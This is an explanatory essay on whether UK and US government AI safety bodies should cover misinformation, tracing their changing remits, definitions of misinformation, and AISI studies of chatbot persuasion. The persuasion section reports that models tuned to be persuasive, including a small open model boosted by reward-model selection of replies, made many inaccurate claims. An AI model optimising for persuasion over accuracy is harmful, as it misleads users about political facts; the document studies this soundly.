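# Should government AI safety bodies cover misinformation?

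## Government AI safety bodies and their changing remits

An AI safety body is a government organisation that tests advanced AI systems and advises on their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States both announced one in November 2023, and the European Union, Japan and several other governments set up their own over the next two years. The UK AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, and the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards.

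Governments broadly agree that AI safety bodies should study whether an AI system could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. They agree much less about misinformation, which is false or misleading content, whether or not it is spread in order to deceive. (Disinformation is falsehood spread in order to deceive.) Some people want misinformation in the remit, the subjects a government assigns to a body, because AI systems can mislead very many people at little cost. Opponents fear that officials with that remit would pressure AI developers to restrict lawful speech. The British and American governments have both narrowed the stated remits of their bodies since 2023, and senior officials in both countries mentioned speech when they did so.

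### What an AI safety body does

In November 2023 the British government presented to Parliament the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, which set out the Institute's remit. The Institute took over the research team of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which ministers had announced in April 2023 and backed with an initial £100 million. Its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its three functions were to evaluate advanced AI systems, carry out basic research on AI safety, and pass information between companies, governments, academics and the public.

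An evaluation is a systematic assessment of what a system can do and how well its safeguards work. Evaluators might check whether a model gives useful help to someone planning a cyber-attack. They might also try to break the safeguards, by hand or with automated tools. Some evaluations take place after release, using usage data and incident reports. The department gave two reasons for doing this work inside government. First, developers test their own systems to no common standard, and outsiders cannot verify the results. Second, tests related to national security require sensitive knowledge that only governments hold.

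The department was just as explicit about the Institute's limits. The Institute "is not a regulator" and does not determine government regulation, certify systems as safe or have responsibility for release decisions. Its evaluations are not pass/fail tests and attach no conditions to deployment. Its staff also had no legal power to demand a model for testing, although a company that refused would have broken a pledge. The leading companies had promised the Taskforce priority access to their systems, and the department wrote only that it would "seek" the same for the Institute.

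The American body, CAISI, also works by agreement. *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (CDO Magazine, June 2026) reported that CAISI had signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, covering tests before and after a model's release. These built on earlier partnerships whose terms had to change to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives. A minister's priorities can therefore shape testing agreements even when they aren't written into statute.

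One line in the British paper is in some tension with the disclaimers. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote that it was developing processes for companies to respond to the Institute's findings, "taking action where governments identify potential risks". Companies are expected to act, but face no penalty if they don't. Few people would mind this if the Institute found a gap in a model's safeguards against biological weapons, but they might mind much more if it found that a chatbot was giving answers about an election that officials consider misleading.

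### Misinformation in the British remit of 2023

The founding paper lists four areas for early evaluations: dual-use capabilities, societal impacts, the safety and security of systems, and loss of control. It discusses false and misleading content under two of them, in different ways.

The department listed "large-scale disinformation campaigns" under dual-use capabilities, alongside cyber-crime, biological and chemical science, human persuasion and the acquisition of weapons. The concern in this category is a malicious person with a capable tool. For disinformation, an evaluator asks how much a model helps someone who already intends to deceive. This resembles the question about cyber-attacks, and evaluators can often answer it without deciding whether any disputed claim is true.

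The societal impacts entry includes harms that nobody intends. It covers manipulation and persuasion, biased outputs, impacts on democracy and trust in institutions, psychological effects, privacy and systemic discrimination. The department expected to study some of these after AI systems were released, using data on how people use them. Most of that use is lawful. A person whose opinion changes after asking a chatbot about immigration has done nothing wrong, and usually neither has the company. The worry about state pressure on speech therefore applies much more strongly to this entry than to the one about disinformation campaigns.

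(The paper also mentions deception under loss of control, but there it means an AI system that deceives its own human operators. That is a separate problem from falsehood in public debate.)

In the paper's introduction, the department also warned that realistic but false AI-generated content could reduce public trust in information. Its possible research projects included new methods for reducing the "filter bubble" effects of personalised assistants, meaning their tendency to feed people what they already agree with. This goes further than measurement, because such methods would change which views people meet. It is the closest the paper comes to content regulation, although the Institute could only have offered the methods to companies as advice.

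*Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech* (McKeon, 2025) quotes Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded the Institute, as saying that it would explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to "the most extreme risks of all". Misinformation was therefore explicitly within the original British remit, as well as by implication from the paper. Its inclusion does not show how much work the Institute did on misinformation. The department wrote that early evaluations would "likely" cover the four areas, and it did not divide money or staff among them.

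### The British change of February 2025

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the new Labour government, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name would reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on problems including how to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children.

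The release contains two statements that are hard to reconcile. Kyle said that the work of the Institute "won't change", but a few paragraphs earlier the government had written that the Institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Ian Hogarth, the Institute's chair, also emphasised continuity, saying that the focus had been on security from the start. The press mostly reported a change. McKeon wrote that the Institute would "drop" its focus on bias and free speech, and noted that its existing remit also included the wider societal impacts of AI. Critics outside government also read the release as announcing a change.

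Ten days later the government again explained the change. In a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said that the new name better reflected the team's "essential remit" and the priorities it had "always focussed on", and that its work "doesn't centre on freedom of speech, or deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". On the same day, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons committee on science, innovation and technology. He said that the change brought the Institute into line with what the public expects of such an organisation, and that the Institute would not focus on "issues such as bias or freedom of speech".

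The two claims are consistent only if the Institute had never concentrated on those subjects, which is what Kyle argued in Parliament. That does not describe the stated remit well, because the 2023 paper included biased outputs and systemic discrimination in one of its four evaluation areas, and Sunak had named bias and misinformation together. It may describe how staff spent their time, and Hogarth was in a position to know. Most likely, the stated remit was wider than the working programme, and in February 2025 ministers narrowed the remit to bring it closer to the programme.

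It is harder to tell what happened to misinformation, because none of the three texts uses that word or "disinformation". "Freedom of speech" appears roughly where one would expect those words, which is odd, since the 2023 paper had never listed it as a subject of study. The phrase could mean that the Institute will not touch misleading content, or that it will not rule on what people may say, which would leave it free to measure how persuasive or deceptive a model is. Kyle's wording to Parliament fits the second meaning better, since "deciding what counts" describes judging. He also said in the press release that the renewed focus would protect citizens from people who would use AI against "our institutions, democratic values, and way of life", which would include those running an organised disinformation campaign. AISI has continued to publish persuasion studies, which measure how far a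 conversation with an AI system shifts people's views.

Ministers kept in the remit some content harms, meaning harms that come from what a message says or shows. These included fraud, which works by deceiving people, and sexual images of children, both of which criminal law already forbids. In effect, the government kept unlawful content and dropped, or at least played down, lawful content.

Kyle's letter to Onwurah also does not assign misinformation to another programme. He assured her that other parts of his department were dealing with bias and freedom of speech, and he named two programmes. The Fairness Innovation Challenge supports technical and social remedies for bias and discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance aims at safe and responsible adoption of AI across the economy. As he described them, neither has much to do with false or misleading content.

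### The American sequence

The US AI Safety Institute began in November 2023 under President Biden's executive order on AI. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, its purpose was to assess AI risks, publish safety benchmarks and convene a consortium of outside organisations. President Trump revoked Biden's order within a week of returning to office in January 2025.

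On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, renamed the Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He was blunter than Kyle had been. "Censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security," he said, and innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The passage, reproduced in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, gives no example of the Institute censoring anything, and the Institute had no power to do so. Lutnick may have meant that voluntary standards can shape what companies let their systems output. That is possible, but he did not argue for it.

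The new tasks were narrower on paper. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, and help industry write voluntary security standards. It would also assess foreign AI systems and look for hidden vulnerabilities in them. By March 2026 a slide deck from NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI, none of which concerns AI's effect on US public debate: the spread of AI through the US economy, an international environment that favours American AI, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection of American AI from adversaries.

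In its AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, seven weeks after the renaming, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. The instruction went to NIST as a whole and concerned a document older than CAISI. It did not change CAISI's task list, which did not mention misinformation.

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Congress ordered it in a 2020 law. Its first part covers how to think about AI risks and what makes a system trustworthy, and its second part sorts the practical work into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. The traits of a trustworthy system include being valid and reliable, safe, secure, transparent, and fair, with harmful biases managed. Misinformation has no heading of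 its own, and a system that states falsehoods would fall short mainly on validity and reliability.

In July 2024, NIST covered the subject at more length in the Generative AI Profile, a companion to the framework. The profile lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. One, "information integrity", is the risk that these systems make it easier to produce and spread content that blurs fact with opinion or fiction, including for large misinformation or disinformation campaigns. Another, "confabulation", is the risk that a system confidently makes false statements, commonly called hallucinations. For each risk, NIST suggested voluntary actions that organisations could take.

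The White House instruction names the framework but not the profile, which covers misinformation more fully. NIST may well revise both, since the profile depends on the framework for its structure. Even if NIST deletes the references to misinformation, companies could still track it as a risk, but they would lose the federal government's suggestion that they do so and some shared vocabulary for the work.

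The consortium was the last to change. On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, dropping "safety", and tied the change to a recommendation in the Action Plan. It had started in 2024 with about 200 members and grown to about 280, though FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* found no public record of its meetings, goals or accomplishments. Its six task groups would cover testing and evaluation, risks and impacts, evaluation science, documentation, chemical and biological security, and the "bias and limitations" of generative tools. The last is a little surprising, given the politics. Bias remained a technical topic in the American consortium more than a year after British ministers had said that their institute would not focus on it.

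### The position in December 2026

NIST has apparently not finished the revision. In August 2026, thirteen months after the Action Plan, its website still carried a notice that a revised version was "in progress", so the 2023 text seems to remain current.

The name of the American body has changed again, for reasons unrelated to misinformation. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order requiring federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" in documents other than statutes (the text is in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*). CAISI remained the same office but became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and its consortium became the NIST SI Consortium, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

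The center's task list is also nearly the same as in June 2025. On its current page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, NIST lists six tasks for the center and tells it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Misinformation is not listed. The closest task is to assess "malign foreign influence" arising from the use of adversaries' systems, and the center has tested Chinese models for political slant. Because that task is limited to adversaries' systems, the list would not cover an American model that misled American users in the same way.

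Several bills would affect the center, and none of them appears to bring misinformation in.

- The House Science Committee voted unanimously in June 2026 to write the center into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that members argued about money and staffing. The bill would authorise $20 million a year, against an appropriation of up to $10 million for 2026, and its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called the figure insufficient. The committee also approved a separate bill directing NIST to support research and standards for determining the origin of digital content. That touches on misinformation from the side, since one can often establish where an image came from without ruling on whether its message is true.
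- Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted a broader framework in June. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, described it as a mixture of existing federal programmes put into statute and a temporary override of state AI laws. By 1 December, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act, which the two had written together, and might go ahead without him. The reported changes concern state laws, safety incidents and AI systems that help to build new ones.
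- The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, is the one with teeth. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reported that the reviews would look at serious cyber threats and at chemical, biological and radiological weapons.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and take over in January 2027, so any of this could change.

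The White House has also acted on AI, without redefining the center's subjects. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary government access to frontier models for up to 30 days before developers share them with other trusted partners, and it expressly rules out mandatory licensing. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that officials had finalised the resulting framework in August but not published it, so it is hard to know exactly what the tests cover. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force and gave it 120 days to produce recommendations. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists its topics as cybersecurity, biosecurity, standards and how companies report breaches. The recommendations are due in early 2027 and could affect the center's remit.

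A less formal change may matter more. In November 2026 the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported, citing two anonymous former officials, that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Some critics feared that the White House might alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center, so the evidence for the arrangement comes only from those two former officials. If they are right, the center's reporting line has changed without any change to its written remit.

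### Remit and power

A government body's remit is the list of subjects it covers, while its powers are what it can make other people do or stop them from doing. American and British politicians have tended to confuse the two, but the records of both countries' AI safety bodies are easier to understand when the two are kept separate.

In 2023, AISI had a very wide remit but almost no power. It could study the effects of AI on democracy but could not compel a company to hand over a model or change one. Under the American AI Security Act, the National Security Agency would review models only for a short list of weapons and cyber threats, but developers generally could not deploy a model without carrying out its recommendations. The European Union's AI Office has a wider remit and more power than AISI, because it enforces binding rules on the developers of general-purpose models.

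Removing a subject from a safety body's remit changes what officials study and advise on, but not the state's legal authority over speech. The British change of 2025 took no censorship power away from AISI, because AISI had none. The same is true of CAISI, and deleting the word "misinformation" from a voluntary framework removes no such power either.

A misinformation remit could endanger lawful speech even if the safety body has no formal powers. Governments can informally press private companies to restrict speech that the governments could not lawfully restrict themselves, a practice American lawyers call jawboning. A safety body that relies on companies' goodwill for access, and reports to ministers who award contracts and write regulations, might become a channel for that pressure. The likelihood depends less on which subjects the body covers than on who receives its findings and what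 those people can do to the company.

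## What counts as misinformation

An official working on misinformation has to decide what the word covers before testing anything. Many policy writers start from a 2017 report by Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation.

Wardle and Derakhshan sorted content by whether it is false and whether the person sharing it means harm. They define misinformation as false information shared without meaning harm, such as a mistaken rumour about a terrorist attack, and disinformation as false information knowingly shared to cause harm. Malinformation is genuine information shared to cause harm, often by making private material public. Their examples include the leak of emails from Emmanuel Macron's campaign just before the final vote in the 2017 French presidential election.

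Officials have since used looser versions. *The Censorship Industrial Complex* (Weingarten 2025), a journalist's statement to a US Senate subcommittee, quotes definitions from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects American computer networks and infrastructure. CISA defined malinformation as content "based on fact, but used out of context to mislead, harm, or manipulate". That would include a leaked email, but it could also include an accurate statistic on a campaign leaflet if an official thinks the leaflet leaves out context. CISA defined disinformation as anything someone deliberately creates to mislead, harm or manipulate, without expressly requiring that it be false.

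By contrast, the National Academies' *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025), a report from the main US scientific advisory body, leaves both intent and harm out of its definition. Intent belongs to a person, not a piece of content, and is often impossible to establish once many people have passed the content on. The report's committee left out harm partly because it presumed that all misinformation does at least a little, and partly because researchers still disagree about how much. Under this definition, disinformation is misinformation spread by someone who knows it is untrue. The definition suits AI systems better than the 2017 scheme because a chatbot's false answer often has no author whose intent anyone could examine.

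*Fake News and Misinformation* recounts a similar argument among philosophers about disinformation. Luciano Floridi and James Fetzer both described it as content that its source believes is false and spreads to mislead, which makes it much like lying. Don Fallis objected that such accounts are too narrow. He defines disinformation as misleading information that has the function of misleading people, which it can have even if nobody deliberately lies. The difference matters if a company trains a chatbot to win arguments and never checks whether its claims are true.

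### Neighbouring notions

A model's own factual errors, which NIST calls "confabulation", are the category closest to misinformation. Read literally, the broad definition covers every such error, including a wrong melting point for tin, but most people tend to keep the word for falsehoods that spread or that bear on public questions. The National Academies committee conceded that the term is not neutral, because researchers study misinformation to understand and control something they think may be harmful. An engineer can count a model's errors without having that aim.

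Persuasion means changing someone's mind, and true claims can do that. *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), by a team based mostly at AISI, includes an example. In one experiment, the team instructed OpenAI's GPT-4o to argue for a randomly chosen set of views on subjects such as immigration or climate change, using only accurate information and logical argument. If the model followed the instruction, it tried to persuade its users without misinforming them.

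Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, for instance by exploiting fear or loneliness. It often involves lying, but it doesn't have to. A chatbot can manipulate a frightened user by repeatedly showing her accurate crime reports until she buys an alarm.

Synthetic media are images, audio or video that a computer has generated or altered, whether or not they deceive anyone. A generated diagram in a textbook is synthetic but harmless, while a genuine photograph with the wrong date can mislead thousands of people. Whether content is illegal is also a separate question. Fraud depends on falsehood, but the harm of sexual images of children has nothing to do with truth, and most false statements are lawful in both Britain and the United States.

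### Seven test cases

Seven hypothetical cases show where these notions overlap and where they come apart.

- A. A chatbot gives a voter the wrong registration deadline.
- B. A foreign intelligence service runs thousands of AI personas that post mostly true claims.
- C. Someone releases a faked recording of an election candidate.
- D. A chatbot disputes official health advice, and officials later revise the advice.
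- E. A developer tunes a chatbot to persuade people, and it makes many inaccurate claims.
- F. A satirist publishes a generated video of a government minister.
- G. A criminal uses AI to write messages that impersonate a bank and steal money.

| Case | Is the content false? | Does anyone mean to deceive? | Notions it falls under |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Model error, misinformation |
| B | Mostly not, but the identities are | Yes, about who is speaking | Malinformation, manipulation, persuasion with true claims |
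| C | Yes | Usually | Disinformation, synthetic media, sometimes illegal content |
| D | Disputed | No | Misinformation on some standards and not on others |
| E | Often | Not necessarily | Misinformation, model error, persuasion; perhaps disinformation on Fallis's account |
| F | Yes, taken literally | No | Synthetic media; misinformation for viewers who think it real |
| G | Yes | Yes | Disinformation, illegal content |

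Some of these entries could change even if the content doesn't. The video in case F is harmless as long as viewers know it is satire. If someone cuts off the caption and reposts the clip as news, it becomes close to case C. A tester who has only the file can't tell which case it is.

Case C also depends on what the fake voice says. British election law forbids false statements of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct. So a faked confession to an affair may well be illegal during a campaign, but a faked announcement of an unpopular tax policy may not be.

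In case B the deception is about who is speaking and how many of them there are. A fact-checker reviewing each post separately would pass nearly all of them, but readers would still be left wrongly believing that thousands of their fellow citizens hold a certain view. The foreign interference offence in Britain's National Security Act 2023 can cover a person who misrepresents his identity, even if the information he spreads is true.

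Governments usually define safety bodies' remits by type of harm or type of actor, and misinformation spans several types of each. Case G is plain falsehood, and AISI already covers it as fraud. Case B may contain no false claims, yet it is what most people have in mind when they worry about foreign influence. The American center's task on "malign foreign influence" would not cover it if the foreign service ran its personas on an American model. Cases A and D involve no criminal or foreign power, so they fit none of the security categories. Removing the word "misinformation" from a remit would therefore still leave a good deal of falsehood covered, and adding it would not clearly bring in case B.

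### False according to whom, and as of when

Anyone who labels a claim false needs a standard for judging it as of a particular date. The National Academies committee defined misinformation about science as information that asserts or implies claims "inconsistent with the weight of accepted scientific evidence at the time". The weight of evidence depends on the quality of studies as well as their number. By this test, the claim that vaccines cause autism was plainly false in 2024, because researchers had studied the question many times and the evidence was decisively against it.

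Case D is harder. The committee recounts that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists broadly agreed that the virus spread through contaminated surfaces, and that as evidence accumulated they came to agree that it spread through the air. Suppose a chatbot had told people at the start that wiping down surfaces did little good. Under the committee's definition, the same answer would have been misinformation at first but not later.

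The committee judges claims against the evidence, however, and official advice can lag behind it. If the evidence already favoured the chatbot's answer in case D before officials updated their advice, the answer was never misinformation under this definition. A government body that checked answers against government advice would wrongly label it misinformation. A body inside government may be especially prone to this mistake because the advice is published, easy to cite and comes from colleagues.

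Some disputes that look factual are really about values. American doctors have argued for decades over whether women should start breast cancer screening at 40 or 50, and each side has accused the other in scientific journals of spreading misinformation or giving unethical advice. The committee thought the data support either age. Doctors who favour 40 accept more false alarms in order to find more cancers, while those who favour 50 want to avoid needless treatment and save scarce resources. Expert advice also varies by country. Britain's National Health Service recommends e-cigarettes to people trying to quit smoking, while American scientists are divided about them, so it is hard to say what the correct answer would be for a chatbot with users in both countries.

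The political scientist Roger Pielke, in *Stone of Madness*, doubts that expert consensus can serve as the standard. He asks who counts as an expert, what happens when a political faction captures the process, and how a consensus could ever change if people use it to separate truth from misinformation. The committee partly agreed, writing that consensus partly reflects power because journals, guideline panels and funders have platforms that dissenters lack. Still, scientists overturned the consensus view about surfaces, so a consensus can be revised. Pielke's worry is strongest where labeling a claim misinformation has consequences, for example if companies train their models never to give the dissenting answer.

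Even careful researchers struggle to write down the accepted answers. For their experiment, Luettgau and colleagues drew up a reference set of claims and accepted answers, with eight true and eight false statements on each of climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. They took the true statements from reports by reputable British think tanks of varied political leanings, but several of the answers are still open to challenge.

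- They marked as true the statement that renewables already provide 50% of UK energy. That is roughly right for electricity and wrong for energy as a whole, because most British heating and transport still burn gas or oil.
- They marked as false the statement that some scientists have claimed that lockdowns had a minimal effect on death rates. Some researchers have claimed just that, whether or not they are right. The economists Jonas Herby, Lars Jonung and Steve Hanke did so in 2022.
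- They marked as true the statement that migration to the UK "is widely expected to drop in 2024", which could only be a correct answer for a short time.
- They marked as false the statement that sanitising desks is agreed to greatly reduce the spread of COVID-19 at work. In 2020 that was close to official advice.

None of this seriously weakens their experiment, which compared people who used chatbots with people who used a search engine on the same statements. It would matter far more if a government body used such a list to grade a company's model and published the grade.

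The choice of claims can greatly change a model's measured error rate, even if the model stays the same. Suppose a safety body builds a reference set of 100 claims. The evidence on 80 of them is settled. Informed people still disagree about the other 20, so the body grades answers on those by whether they match the official position. A model gets 4 of the settled claims wrong and departs from the official position on 10 of the contested ones. Its error rate is 5% (4 out of 80) on the settled claims and 14% (14 out of 100) on the whole set.

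The overall score is a weighted average of the two parts:

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 14%

If 40 of the 100 claims were contested, and the model erred and departed at the same rates, the score would be 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 50%, or 23%. Whoever chooses the mix of claims can therefore strongly affect the score.

Mixing settled and contested claims can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a second model gets 12 of the 80 settled claims wrong but agrees with the official position on all 20 contested ones. It makes three times as many errors on settled claims as the first model, yet its overall score of 12% looks better. A company could therefore get a good grade by training its model to agree with officials, which is probably easier than making it more accurate. If officials later adopted the first model's answer on 5 of the 10 claims where it had disagreed with them, its score would fall to 9% and the second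 model's would rise to 17%, although neither model had changed.

The body could avoid most of this by reporting the parts separately. It would say that the first model was wrong on 5% of settled claims and agreed with the government on half of the contested ones. The second figure is not an error rate. Someone still has to decide which claims are settled, and an item can look safe and be wrong, as the statement about renewable energy shows.

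### Whether anyone can define the term neutrally

Critics argue that the word "misinformation" is itself biased, which is a deeper problem than the choice of claims. *Misleading Panic over Misinformation*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argues that people commonly apply the word to claims that are not objectively false but that they consider misleading. Some of the paper's critics replied that the author should have adopted Wardle's definitions. The author answered, in another Cato Institute publication, that the usual formula of "false or misleading" is "hopelessly subjective" as a basis for policy. What misleads one person may not mislead another, so the author and the critics could each classify the other's work as misinformation.

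Weingarten makes the same complaint more forcefully, saying that the labels rest on subjective judgments about which news and views are legitimate. His complaint is strongest against CISA's version of malinformation, where the content is true and the label depends entirely on an official's view of the context. It has little force against cases A and G, because the date voter registration closes and whether a message really came from the bank don't depend on anyone's politics.

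Some academics are sceptical too. In *What's Wrong with Misinformation?*, Brian Martin examined several studies of COVID misinformation and concluded that the researchers assumed they possessed the truth and ignored struggles over who decides what counts. In *Misinformation Mistakes*, Eric Winsberg (2024) objects that philosophers writing about misinformation often merge epistemic and moral concerns, treating "this claim is poorly supported" and "it is wrong to spread this claim" as one judgment. The 2017 scheme is open to that objection because harm is one of its two tests. The National Academies committee avoided it in part by taking harm out of the definition.

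The committee's early working definition of misinformation was information that counters the consensus in science. The committee's chair, Kasisomayajula Viswanath, acknowledged in an article published by the Pulitzer Center that this raised the questions of when something is a consensus and when dissent is legitimate. The committee later changed the definition.

Restricting the word "misinformation" to plainly false claims would leave out most of what people worry about. According to an essay in Scientific American, researchers who study only obviously false claims escape criticism but overlook the larger part of the problem, and those who study misleading content that isn't false invite charges of bias. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated in *Science* in 2024 that vaccine-sceptical material on Facebook that fact-checkers had not flagged did about 46 times as much to lower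 Americans' intention to get vaccinated as the material they had flagged as misinformation, mainly because far more people saw it. But some of the unflagged material was accurate news reporting, and critics fear that officials would treat accurate news as misinformation.

The National Academies committee discusses a headline of this kind. The *Washington Post* reported in 2022 that vaccinated people now made up a majority of COVID deaths. This was true, and consistent with the vaccine working well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 900 of 1,000 vulnerable people are vaccinated and 1% of them die, while 5% of the 100 unvaccinated die. Then 9 vaccinated and 5 unvaccinated people die, so most of the dead are vaccinated even though the vaccine cuts the risk of death by four-fifths. Opponents of vaccines shared the headline widely, apparently because they took it to mean that vaccines don't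 work.

The committee answered the charge of subjectivity by identifying the claim that a piece of content implies and checking it against the evidence. The headline implied to some readers that the vaccines were ineffective, which is false. The committee also wanted empirical evidence that people had been misled, since a researcher's hunch isn't enough. This addresses Cato's point about differences between people, because an experimenter can show readers a text and measure what they believe afterwards. Such experiments are slow, though, and their results hold only for the readers in the sample. They also can't settle cases like D, where the truth of the claim is itself in dispute.

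People also disagree about how common misinformation is because they define it differently. Cato describes meaningful misinformation as a small share of online content that mostly reaches communities already inclined to believe it. Ecker and colleagues (2025), in *Why misinformation must not be ignored*, reply that its prevalence is more than negligible "if reasonably inclusive definitions are applied". Both could be right, since a broad definition catches more. Advocates of a misinformation remit risk using a broad definition to show that the problem is large and a narrow one to show that officials can identify it neutrally. Ecker and colleagues also hold that misinformation affects important beliefs and behaviours. Altay and Mercier (2026), in *Misinformation is a symptom*, agree that nobody should ignore it, but they think people accept it because of deeper problems such as polarisation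 and mistrust. If so, an AI safety body could do little about misinformation even with a perfectly neutral test for it.

The University of Edinburgh's Usher Institute (2026) wrote in a summary of evidence for British policymakers that debates over terms should not distract from action on harms. It added that policy is moving away from sorting content into types and towards making the wider information environment more resilient. This doesn't help a testing body much, because testers who score a model's answers have to decide which answers are wrong, though it may be good advice for a ministry that funds media literacy classes.

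*Misinformed about misinformation* gives researchers more practical advice. It recommends that they state exactly which form of misinformation they studied, and that they be open about the assumptions behind calling some content misleading and some people misled. An AI safety body could do the same by publishing every claim in its reference set with the accepted answer, the evidence and the date. Outsiders could then dispute a single entry without rejecting the whole exercise. For example, anyone who knows the difference between electricity and energy could dispute an entry in the AISI team's list.

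## Evidence on how AI systems mislead and persuade

A chatbot can argue for a position, as in case E, or get a fact wrong, as in case A. Researchers mostly study the first through persuasion studies and the second through audits, in which they put questions to chatbots and grade the answers. They usually don't test how voters respond to the answers in an audit. AISI has run some of the largest persuasion studies, while non-profits and companies have run most of the audits.

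### AISI's large persuasion study

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the preprint of a study by AISI and four universities that *Science* published in December 2025. It describes three experiments on 76,977 British adults.

Participants rated their agreement with statements about a political issue on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a written conversation with one of 19 AI models and rated the statements again. The researchers had told the model to persuade the person to adopt one of 707 stances, using a strategy picked at random from eight. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The effect is the gap between the two groups' average ratings afterwards, so an effect of 10 points means that average agreement ended 10 points higher than in the control group, not that one person in ten changed sides.

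Post-training, the work a developer does on a model after its initial training, made a large difference. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted people's views by 11.8 points and its August 2024 version by 8.6, although the team assumed the two were the same size. By comparison, the team estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add about 1.6 points.

The team also did its own post-training. It trained a "reward model" on past conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds, had the chatbot draft at least 12 replies at each turn, and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 GPT-4o. People with little money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot that isn't subject to a large company's safeguards.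 The same method added only about 0.6 points on average to commercial models.

Personalisation had a much smaller effect than many people had feared. The researchers gave some models the participant's opening rating and reasons, and in some versions also details such as age and party. This increased persuasion by 0.4 points on average and never by more than one point.

Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points. That was 27% more than the 8.3 points from telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques that campaigners rate highly did worse than this plain instruction, including deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about the other person's experiences and listens.

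Some of the facts were false. The team had a model with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 checkable claims from 0 to 100, and counted those scoring above 50 as accurate. By that measure, 19% were inaccurate. The ratings agreed fairly well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample (a correlation of 0.84), but grading political claims is subject to the reference-set problem, so 19% is a rough estimate. Comparisons between models are more reliable because the same grader judged them all.

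The comparisons mostly show the same pattern. When the researchers told the March 2025 GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. In the combinations of model and method that the team estimated to be most persuasive, the chatbot made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate. The average condition had 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. That is roughly 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with 0.9.

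The authors warn that they did not show that the models persuaded people by misleading them. When they told one model, Llama-3.1-405B, to use made-up information, it became no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, the number of inaccurate claims also had no detectable link with persuasion once they allowed for the total number of claims. The test with made-up information is weak evidence, however, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, which is too small a change to reveal much about the effect of falsehood.

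AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* offers a possible explanation in its summary: a model that keeps adding claims eventually runs out of reliable facts and starts to produce weaker ones. If so, people who build a chatbot to persuade would also misinform its users without meaning to.

### AI against skilled human persuaders

The 2025 experiments compared models with one another, so they could not show whether a chatbot is more persuasive than a person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They first released the preprint in June 2026 as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* and later added a follow-up survey.

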